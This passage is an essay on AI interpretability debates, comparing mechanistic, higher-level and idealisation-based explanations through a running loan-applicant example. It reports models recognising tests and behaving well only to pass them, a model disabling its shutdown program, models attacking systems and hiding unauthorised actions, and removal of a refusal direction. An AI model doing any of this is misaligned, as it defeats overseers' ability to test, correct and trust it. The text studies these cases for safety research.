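Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a general reason to expect more successful circuits, though the first few might be lucky finds in systems that mostly have no clear structure. They argue that a network can generalise only by picking up regularities in its training data, and that the data have regularities because the world does.

They define structure as compressibility. A system has structure if someone can describe what generates its behaviour more briefly than by listing the behaviour itself. A complete record of a swinging pendulum's positions could fill a book, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. Random noise has no such short description.

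Suppose engineers train a network to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, using 8,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. A network that had only memorised those answers would have no basis for answering the other 2,000. If the network also gets those right, its weights must contain something more compact than a table of answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network's internal steps form an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract. They acknowledge that some networks have memorised answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

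The argument makes it likely that a network contains something to extract, but not that a person could read it. A description can be far shorter than a list of everything a network does and still be too long for a person to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The field also has no agreed measure of how simple an explanation is, as the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) acknowledges.

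They go on to define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks, all of which the account of the quotation marks has:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that are really there, in this case particular neurons and an attention head, and not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a chain of causes from input to output without gaps. A correlation wouldn't be enough, and neither would a statement of purpose such as "it is trying to write valid code".
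- Falsifiable: an experiment could have shown it to be wrong, for instance if a transplant had left the output unchanged.

Even a perfect explanation of this kind would fail if people couldn't grasp the concepts in it. Some of a network's concepts may be unfamiliar but learnable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's behaviour but that no human could learn, even with teaching.

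Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or absent. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version or define the class of complexity. They say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless something like the weak form is true, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider their direction.

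Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede limits that would remain even if the principle were true. Explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes from the start that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. Marta and the developer needed different explanations because they had different purposes.

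Explaining a network also has limited reach because people rarely deal with a model on its own. The bank's system includes a network, a 10% cut-off and a loan officer. A complete account of the network would explain Marta's 12% but not why the bank refuses people at 12%. Such an account explains even less of a system's behaviour when the system lets a model search the web or combines several models, because the behaviour may then come from how its parts interact.

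### From single answers to the whole network

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reach a similar position by criticizing ordinary explanation tools. Most research on explainable AI follows what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate tools and match each one to a particular audience and question. Some tools score the inputs that influenced a decision, and others produce counterfactual explanations like the one about Marta's card debt. Kästner and Crook accept that such tools help people in particular cases, but argue that their results, however many are collected, don't show how a network works as a whole.

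Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, the model classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlighted the label would show that it had affected the answer, but not why a model built to recognise objects should respond to writing. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and let them predict others like it. Kästner and Crook ask what could happen if an airport scanned for weapons with a system that had the same weakness.

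They propose that researchers study networks as biologists study organisms, by combining many methods in one investigation. They take as their example the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. For each neuron in the early layers, the team first generated an image that activated it strongly. They also grouped similar neurons into families. The team then traced the connections back from the curve neurons and found that earlier neurons detect small stripes and edges, which later neurons assemble into lines and then into curves.

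The team also tested the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, to check whether they responded only to certain curved objects, and the neurons still responded. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following the team's explanation, and the replacement responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, yet the team could describe what it does in a few sentences.

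This is strong evidence, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to yield a working replacement. But it concerns only one circuit in the early layers of an image model, and people already had the concept of a curve. Kästner and Crook want explanations of a network's entire organisation, of which the curve circuit is only a part.

Kästner and Crook argue that the size of a model such as GPT-3 doesn't rule out explaining it by its parts, since nobody has to examine all 175 billion parameters. Patterns recur, as when many neurons detect the same curve at different angles, and a fairly abstract account is sometimes enough. If people lack the right concepts, they can invent new ones, as scientists have always done. Kästner and Crook also expect that what researchers learn about one model will often carry over to another, which would help researchers keep up with new releases. If it doesn't,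 they see some benefit in delay, since requiring an explanation before a risky system goes into use would give politicians time to react. They say that only serious attempts will show how far networks divide into understandable parts.

### Amodei's case for urgency

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that attempts to explain networks by their parts can't wait, because researchers' understanding of AI is in a race with the growing power of the models. In 2025, he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

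The argument is strongest for deception. Developers can find many faults by watching what a model does, but a model that deceives people might behave well whenever they test it. Amodei likens testing for deception this way to asking people whether they are terrorists. Evidence from inside the model wouldn't depend on its outputs in the same way. Amodei also hopes that such evidence would help developers block tricks that get round a model's safeguards, and would let people use models for tasks such as mortgage assessment, where the law may require an explanation.

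The goal described in the essay is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model before its release. In an early trial at Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers were still far from the goal. They had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He bet on a reliable scan within five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

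To gain time, Amodei wants more researchers in the field, rules that make companies disclose how they test their models, and limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The case for export limits depends on a view of international politics that someone could reject while agreeing with the rest of the essay.

Urgency is a reason to look for a method that works, but it doesn't show that explaining networks by their parts is that method. A scan of a network might not need a full explanation of its parts, just as a hospital MRI can reveal a tumour without showing how every cell behaves. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should start from large-scale patterns in a network's activity rather than from its neurons and circuits.

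## The case for explaining a network at a higher level

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott advise developers to assume that the search for neurons and circuits will fail. They favour higher-level explanations, which describe patterns across many components without tracing each one, and suggest that a useful "MRI for AI" would work at that level.

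### What other complex systems suggest

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the mind, with emergent properties that appear only when there are enough parts. A single water molecule, for instance, can't freeze. Scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale regularities. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following air molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each brain cell contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also look for large-scale regularities.

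The best-known statement of this idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that we could therefore work out everything else from them. One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen flips from one side of the hydrogens to the other about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms obeys the same laws but doesn't flip, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Someone who knew only the laws and the smallest molecules would probably not have thought of handedness. Anderson concluded that each new level of complexity needs its own concepts, and that psychology is not just applied biology.

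Hendrycks and Hiscott take similar advice from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, who recommended working at the level where the most things stay constant. The small networks that researchers trained on clock arithmetic had different circuits but all shared one scheme, so for them that level would be the scheme.

Scientists can explain a system at a higher level and still study its parts. Anderson spent much of his career working out how the properties of solids arise from their atoms and electrons. A weather-forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes, often several kilometres across, and calculates how the air in each box affects its neighbours. This is still an explanation by parts, but the parts are boxes of air instead of molecules. The comparison with weather supports choosing parts larger than neurons, but not giving up on parts.

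Hendrycks and Hiscott also question whether AI reasoning follows steps that a person could grasp, and call the belief that it does "just that: an assumption". They give the example of a driver who can't say why she chose one parking space over the next, because countless small influences went into the choice. The word "assumption" is fair, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who support explanation by parts, offer their own optimism as a conjecture. The driver example is weaker, because researchers can rerun a network with one influence removed at a time, and no one can do that with her choice. Gao and colleagues used this method to study how a network closes quotation marks, and found steps that a person can follow. It remains unproved that large models often reason this way.

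Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single components reveal little, citing models that keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. This is evidence against any explanation that attributes a behaviour to one layer. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on circuits, because a system with backup components also keeps working when it loses one. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup copying heads, which researchers discovered by studying individual heads.

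The rest of their case is based on the disappointing record of several interpretability methods and the difficulty of compressing a huge model into a paragraph.

### Representation engineering, step by step

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues named and described in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Hendrycks co-wrote that paper, so he is recommending his own line of research. The method borrows from cognitive neuroscience, and Zou and colleagues applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, among other problems. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading a concept from a network's activity and then controlling the network by changing that activity.

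Researchers start with inputs that differ in the concept they are studying. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents the difference between a test and a real conversation. They write some prompts that describe a test and others that describe a real user, run them all through the model, and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer.

A real layer has thousands of neurons, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If their average outputs are (5, 2, 1) on the test prompts and (1, 2, 4) on the real-user prompts, subtracting the second list from the first gives (4, 0, −3). This difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. Its length is 5, since 4² + 3² = 25, and dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0, −0.6).

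To use the direction as a detector, the researchers multiply each neuron's output by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. The average test prompt scores 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, and the average real-user prompt scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.6. A new prompt with activity (4, 7, 2) scores 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, which is above the halfway point of 0.9, so the detector classes it as a test. The researchers should check the detector on prompts that they didn't use to find the direction and that use different wording. If every test prompt they used to find the direction contained the word "exam", the detector might only be detecting that word.

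A detector can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction. To test whether it does, the researchers change the activity partway through the calculation and let the model continue, which is called steering. Subtracting (4, 0, −3) from (4, 7, 2) gives (0, 7, 5), which scores −3, well on the real-user side. If the model now behaves as it does with real users, the direction is probably involved in causing the behavior.

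*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers didn't intend, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered it away from treating the situation as a test, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team simply subtracted the difference in activity between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user.

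The experiment gives a short explanation of the 0%: the model behaved well partly because it treated the situation as a test. Developers could act on this without knowing which circuits were involved. But the experiment doesn't show how the model recognised a test, how that recognition changed its choices, or whether 8% is the rate outside tests. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's recognition of tests and not from side effects of the steering. They also report that several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail in a scenario where another direction had, so directions with the same effect on what the model says about tests can affect its behaviour differently.

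Some higher-level explanations make more specific predictions. If a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. Andy Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 openly available models in 2024, and removing the direction largely stopped the refusals.

Marta's bank could try the same approach. The developer could find the direction that separates files with missed payments from files without, and then use it to score files with blank histories. If those files scored high, the developer would have found the fault that made Marta look risky, and could warn the loan officers the same day. The developer would still need to find the faulty step to repair it properly, because subtracting the direction from every file would also hide real missed payments.

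### Systems that people can predict only by running them

Another argument against studying a network's parts is that researchers couldn't predict what the network would do even if they managed to describe every part. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studies simple programs, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome without going through essentially all its steps. Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between.

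Wolfram's Rule 30 is a likely example of irreducibility. It colours a grid row by row, and each new cell's colour depends on the three cells above it. If the left one is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left one is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white. A single black cell produces a row of three black cells, then a row of black, black, white, white, black. The pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut to the colour of the middle cell in a distant row.

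The ecologist Brian Beckage and two colleagues argued in 2011 that ecosystems are often irreducible too, because species interact in complex ways and create opportunities for new species. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability extend the argument to advanced AI agents. An agent changes its surroundings, which then change what it does next. Even someone who understood every circuit might have no faster way to predict the agent's behavior than to run it in that exact environment.

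If the argument is right, it rules out many detailed forecasts but leaves room for coarse ones. The middle cell of Rule 30 is black in almost exactly half of the first million rows, so it is reasonable to expect about half in the next million. Ecologists may be able to predict a forest's rough mix of species even when they can't predict which tree will fill a gap. Such forecasts work because many separate events average out. Beckage and colleagues warned that in most ecosystems local interactions matter too much for averaging to work perfectly.

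A question can also seem coarse but depend on details. Developers can estimate how often an agent will delete files without permission by averaging over many runs, but whether it will ever do so could depend on one strange chain of events that the average doesn't reveal. People who worry about rare disasters often need to know whether something will ever happen, and a higher-level explanation may be inadequate for that in the same cases as a detailed one.

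The argument also doesn't show that studying the parts is useless for prediction. Nobody has proved that the important behaviour of neural networks is irreducible, and Gao and colleagues used a mechanism to predict a model's mistakes with nested lists. Explaining an event afterwards doesn't require a shortcut either. An investigator may be able to trace how an agent came to delete a file even if nobody could have predicted it, and Beckage and colleagues make a similar point about ecosystems. Marta, too, wants an explanation of a decision the bank has already made.

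### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems it considers important for the safety of future AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress by whether a method helps with a concrete task on today's models.

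One of its investigations explained a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model could disable the shutdown program, and sometimes did. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to follow conflicting instructions to solve all the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A manager might explain an employee's mistake at about the same level, by pointing to conflicting instructions, and changing the prompt was a fair test of that explanation.

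The team favours this approach partly because newer models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and because partial understanding has already proved useful. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five in case very capable AI arrives soon.

Its other reasons concern the difficulty of explaining a network through its parts. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, which would make the parts hard to separate. Cammarata has since argued that researchers misread the classic evidence for this hypothesis. When researchers switch off some components, others can compensate, which makes the results of experiments unclear. Models also increasingly work through long tasks with outside tools, and they choose words partly at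 random along the way, which makes their behaviour even harder to trace. Sparse autoencoders leave out part of a model's activity, and the team saw no sign that this error would disappear.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach, but wrote that they couldn't rule out that it would work with time and investment. They called it one bet among several and did not ask other researchers to stop. Nanda has also expressed a gloomier view. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead" and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

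Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

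Much of Lindsey's explanation is about urgency. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so people need to find out why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore have a greater need for methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

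These are reasons to do other work first, and they would hold even if full decomposition were certain to succeed eventually. If the obstacle is time, a laboratory could return to decomposition when it has more researchers, or AI agents able to do the work, but that extra help would be wasted if decomposition can't work at all. DeepMind's team offers some evidence that it can't, mainly its list of obstacles, but neither change of direction proves it.

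Anthropic had already published examples of work at other levels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that a model can report on and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Each pattern corresponds to a word, but according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a pattern can be active without the model writing its word. Without listing every circuit, this work makes a claim about how a whole model is organised, which is what Kästner and Crook wanted from interpretability. But the readings depend on the tool used to take them. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that noisy positions in the text were spoiling some readings, and presents a version of the tool that mostly discards the bad data.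 Kola Ayonrinde also co-wrote the theory that defends explaining networks through their mechanisms, so researchers evidently don't have to choose one level.

Another Anthropic method produces descriptions in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. The descriptions still helped researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Independent support matters because the describing model can invent thoughts, an objection raised in the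 forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*.

The post also warns that if researchers judge interpretability by how well it performs on tasks, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it leads to understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their discoveries by predicting their effects, let alone effects within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes through small steps. DeepMind's team does allow open-ended exploration driven by curiosity, but tries to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that would test the result.

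### Why a pattern may need a mechanism

Hendrycks and Hiscott believe developers can make significant progress on safety without understanding a model's mechanisms, by checking and changing its representations directly. The Sonnet case partly supports this view. Steering with one pair of prompts revealed a problem the ordinary tests had missed. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although they had taken far more research.

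But researchers can find a pattern without knowing when it will fail. Suppose Anthropic steers a later model in the same way and the rate of misbehaviour stays at 0%. The model may now behave well outside tests too, or it may recognise tests by some other cue, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave, and represent that cue along a direction the researchers didn't alter. In the second case, the detector would show that the old signal had gone even though the model was still treating the situation as a test. To tell these cases apart, researchers could try more realistic tests or trace how information about the situation affects the model's choice of action.

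Hendrycks and Hiscott object that compressed explanations lose rare cases, where the risks often lie. Their preferred method has the same weakness, because a direction calculated from average differences can miss an unusual case.

Research on parts can help choose among patterns. Preliminary work by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) indicates that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Patterns can also guide research on parts. The bank's developer could use the missed-payment direction to find the layer where blank files first look like bad ones, and then search only that layer for the faulty step.

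## The case for simplified explanations as idealisations

The direction that separates missed payments from clean records leaves out nearly everything else the bank's network computes, and so does the sentence telling Marta that she would have got the loan with less card debt. Besides defending such omissions, some philosophers argue that an explanation can contain outright falsehoods and still give people real understanding, and their usual example is a law about gases.

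### What the gas law gets wrong

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas. For a standard quantity of gas called a mole, PV = RT, where R is a constant. The law explains, for example, why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it. Physicists can derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and never attract or repel one another. Real molecules do take up space, and they attract one another, which is why steam condenses into water.

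The falsehood hardly matters when a gas is warm and thin, because its molecules are then far apart most of the time. Physicists can also work out how little it matters, using a longer equation that puts the interactions back:

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −120 cubic centimetres per mole. At ordinary atmospheric pressure a mole fills about 24,500 cubic centimetres, so B/V is about −0.005 and the simple law is wrong by about half a percent. When the same mole fills only 1,000 cubic centimetres, B/V is −0.12 and the real pressure is about 12% below what the law gives, so an engineer designing a high-pressure tank would use a more accurate equation.

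Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. An idealisation misrepresents something rather than just leaving it out. The map of the London Underground omits the streets, but it idealises the tunnels by drawing winding ones as straight lines. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this example and compares the gas law with a less successful idealisation. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM had a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computing, let pollution from roads spread only 5 km, while pollution from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the cut-off was later dropped. The cut-off was a problem because it distorted the comparison people wanted to make, not simply because it was false, since the gas law contains falsehoods too.

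### How a falsehood might help

Catherine Elgin holds that understanding doesn't have to consist of truths. In her view, a model can be "true enough" for its purpose if it displays a feature of the thing it models.

On Michael Strevens's stricter view, a good explanation picks out the factors that made a difference, and an idealisation may distort only the factors that didn't. Setting the forces between molecules to zero, for example, is a vivid way to show the reader that those forces can be ignored.

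Angela Potochnik holds that scientists may also distort factors that do make a difference, if this brings out the one causal pattern they are studying. Vampire bats, for instance, feed neighbours who have failed to find blood that night. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could evolve. In the model, bats do better in the long run by helping those who help them, and the population is infinite and reproduces without sex. Chance and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but the biologists leave them out because they would hide the effect of returned favours.

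Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, think these philosophers give falsehoods too much credit. The longer gas equation, which includes interactions, also shows that they don't matter in a warm, thin gas. The false assumption only makes the calculation easier and the point more noticeable. If the extra terms had stayed large, setting them to zero would have been misleading.

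They make the same point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling put two types of agent on a checkerboard and had them move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own type. The board ended up segregated, even though the agents' rule didn't require it. But the model leaves out real causes of segregation, such as racist laws. Researchers had to survey people's preferences before they could say that Schelling's mechanism operates in any real city.

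Whoever is right about the value of falsehood, Sullivan and Khalifa's argument gives readers a useful way to check an idealisation, by putting back what it removed and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

### A simple model of a complicated one

Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) applies the idea to surrogate models. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and then used to explain it. Critics such as Boris Babic and colleagues say that surrogates offer rationalisations, and that people who rely on them gain only "ersatz understanding". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and says that such explanations must be wrong.

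In Fleisher's reconstruction, critics object that a surrogate probably can't give people much understanding of the network, because it calculates its answer differently and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the gas law has the same two faults and students still learn something about gases from it.

His main example is LIME, the widely used tool that exposed the network which recognised wolves by the snow. To explain Marta's 12%, LIME would make many copies of her file with slightly different debt, income and so on. It would run the network on every copy and fit a simple equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her real file. The equation might start at 12%, add one percentage point for each extra €1,000 of card debt and subtract half a point for each extra €1,000 of income. With €3,000 less debt,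 the equation gives 9%, and so does the network, although the network contains no such equation.

Fleisher finds three signs of idealisation in the surrogate equation. It is simple enough to use with pen and paper. It gives most of Marta's 60 facts a weight of zero, which signals that the reader can ignore them, much as the gas law leaves out the forces between molecules. It also focuses on small changes, the kind an applicant can usually make. Fleisher grants that a plain mistake can also be simple, so these features are signs of idealisation only when the surrogate also predicts well.

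That raises the question of how anyone can know that a surrogate explains the network and doesn't just sound plausible. Fleisher answers that scientists face roughly the same problem with all their models, since nobody can observe the evolution of bats, for example, except through a model. But the bank can test its surrogate by rerunning the network as often as it likes, so it has less excuse than the biologist for leaving its model unchecked.

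In Marta's case, a check would reveal a problem if the bank's version of LIME altered only the fields she filled in. Every copy would then have a blank credit history, so the tool couldn't detect the effect of the blanks or report it, even though they were why she was refused the loan. The equation could match the network on every copy and still treat the fact that decided her case as irrelevant, so it would fail Strevens's standard. Potochnik's standard might accept it as an account of how debt affects people with blank histories, but that wouldn't answer Marta's question.

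Fleisher admits that tools like LIME often give conflicting results about which features mattered, and that well-supported uses may be rare so far. Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out such uses in principle, so both the critics and the people selling these tools need evidence about particular ones.

### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan thinks Fleisher has shown what these tools aim to do, but not that any of them achieves it. For an idealisation to succeed, she argues, someone must first decide what the explanation is for, because that determines which distortions matter. There must also be a recognised way of simplifying, with reasons to think it suits that purpose, and a test that the simplification could fail. Finally, the people who receive the explanation must understand what it is for and where it stops being reliable.

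The main difficulty is choosing the test. Sullivan sets out a few candidates, taking Strevens's view of idealisation as a working assumption. One requires the surrogate to give the same output as the network for every input. Such perfect behavioural faithfulness isn't enough, for the same reason that Ben's formula was a poor account of Anna's running total.

Another candidate test is that removing any combination of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the network's decision unchanged. Physicists do something similar when they put the molecular forces back and watch the extra terms shrink. Sullivan also considers requiring either test to hold only with a high enough probability. That may be enough for a developer, but an applicant usually wants the actual reason rather than the most likely one.

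The removal test is much harder to run on a network than on a gas. If an explanation names three of Marta's 60 facts, the other 57 can be removed in 2⁵⁷ combinations, or about 144 quadrillion. Removing all 57 at once could miss facts that matter, because one may push the estimate up while another pushes it down by the same amount. It's also unclear what removing a fact means. Deleting a field leaves a blank, and this network treats blanks in the credit history much like missed payments.

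Sullivan knew of no one who had run the removal test. She thinks LIME and SHAP, another popular tool for scoring inputs, risk failing as idealisations, partly because other researchers have manipulated the output of both to hide the most important feature.

Counterfactual explanations can mislead even though the bank gets them by running the network itself. A person or program chose the change in Marta's card debt from many others that would also have brought her under 10%, and that choice suggests that debt is what mattered. Advice she can act on may be poor grounds for an appeal, and Sullivan warns that an explanation meant to serve several purposes may have to meet a higher standard.

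A company can also abuse this choice by showing people only the agreeable explanations out of many true ones, which Sullivan calls "explanation hacking". Such explanations can mislead people even if they pass every mathematical test.

### Checking an explanation against the world

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a different defence, also called computational interpretabilism. It concerns scientists who use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease. Oh argues that their explanations need only "bounded factivity", which means being true within openly stated limits. The scientists then gain understanding by going back and forth between the model, the explanation, existing knowledge and new experiments.

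Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained models on stained sections of human pancreas and used several explanation tools to see which parts of the tissue the models relied on. Doctors usually concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin. The best model relied more on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue.

The researchers then turned what they saw into measurements, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and islets, the clusters of cells that make hormones. They compared patients with other people, adjusting for age, sex and body mass. The patients' islets were significantly closer to fat cells, which suggests that chemical signals from the fat may affect the islets. Klein and colleagues also reported limitations, including difficulty marking out the tissue automatically.

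This is a good use of an explanation, but it isn't good evidence that the explanation was faithful, because the measurements tested a claim about the pancreas rather than the model. If a tool had highlighted fat cells by mistake, and they had still turned out to be closer in patients, the medical finding would hold even though the explanation of the model was wrong. A false explanation can suggest a true hypothesis, and this does little harm as long as scientists then test the hypothesis.

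This approach can't help Marta. Her question is about the network, so the bank can test its answer only on the network itself, with no equivalent of the pancreas to measure. Oh's argument covers scientific models trained on labelled data, not cases like hers, and it excludes generative models such as the ones behind chatbots. Oh also concedes that the paper rests on a single case study and gives no measurable criterion for how tight the bounds should be. Without one, an explanation that is "true within limits" could be very good or fairly bad.

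### Understanding instead of explanation

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" (the X in XAI, short for explainable AI). Adrian Erasmus and colleagues had argued that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, however complex, just as they apply to anything else. Páez considers and rejects each of the four.

In Carl Hempel's account of explanation, the best known, we explain an event by deducing it from true general laws and the starting conditions. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a network's weights can serve as the laws. Páez replies that the weights are particular facts about one artefact, not general laws. Hempel also had a statistical version, in which the laws only make the event very likely. But being told that a reliable cat detector will probably answer "cat" to a picture of a cat teaches us nothing about how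 it does so. The other two accounts require physical causes, such as colliding particles, whereas a network is a piece of mathematics that can run on many different chips.

Anyone who has a network's weights can read the values in its hidden layers, so one part of this argument fails. Páez claims that nobody can verify these values and that a true description of the network is therefore unattainable. Training could have produced many other sets of weights with the same accuracy, but that doesn't make it uncertain which set the bank is running.

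In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) offers a way to keep more of the old theory. Buijsman agrees that a network is a mathematical object and has no causes in the strict sense. But its outputs still depend on its inputs, parameters and training data, and an explanation can show what would have been different if one of these had changed. This kind of explanation seems to be enough for the transplant experiments of Gao and colleagues, whatever one calls the result.

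Páez's positive proposal, which doesn't depend on the attack on explanation, is to aim for understanding and judge it by what people can do. A loan officer understands the network to the extent that she can predict what it would do with a different file, or notice when it has gone wrong. A surrogate that gives her these abilities is "true enough", in Elgin's phrase, and Páez adds that it should be "causal enough". Páez prefers surrogates that cover a whole model to tools like LIME, which report the features that mattered in one case but not how they work together.

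One advantage of this standard is that people can fail it. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better than people given no explanation at naming the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people name the factor but not predict the advice. So the rules gave people some understanding, but probably less than they would need to catch a mistake.

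### Who knows where the simplification fails?

The gas law is safe to use because people can tell when it becomes too inaccurate. An engineer can look up B for carbon dioxide and estimate the error before relying on the law, and the error grows gradually as the gas gets denser. Nobody has an equation like this for the error in a surrogate of a neural network, and that error may not grow gradually. A network could penalise card debts up to €6,000 lightly and debts just above that very heavily, and a straight line fitted to the smaller debts would not show the change.

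People have some evidence of where a simplified explanation holds. LIME compares its equation's outputs with the network's on the altered copies, and Fleisher notes that it warns the user when the match is poor. This measures the range over which that particular explanation is accurate, provided the copies resemble real applications and include changes to the fields that matter.

But the applicant may not know what the toolmaker knows. Sullivan points out that the gas law works partly because its users generally know enough physics to see where it idealises. Räz calls labelling idealisations a minimal requirement and warns that later work often drops the labels. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, says that explanations that conceal critical limitations can deceive even when nobody intends it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations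 for spotting fake reviews, still describes a choice between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories only weakly tied to what the model did.

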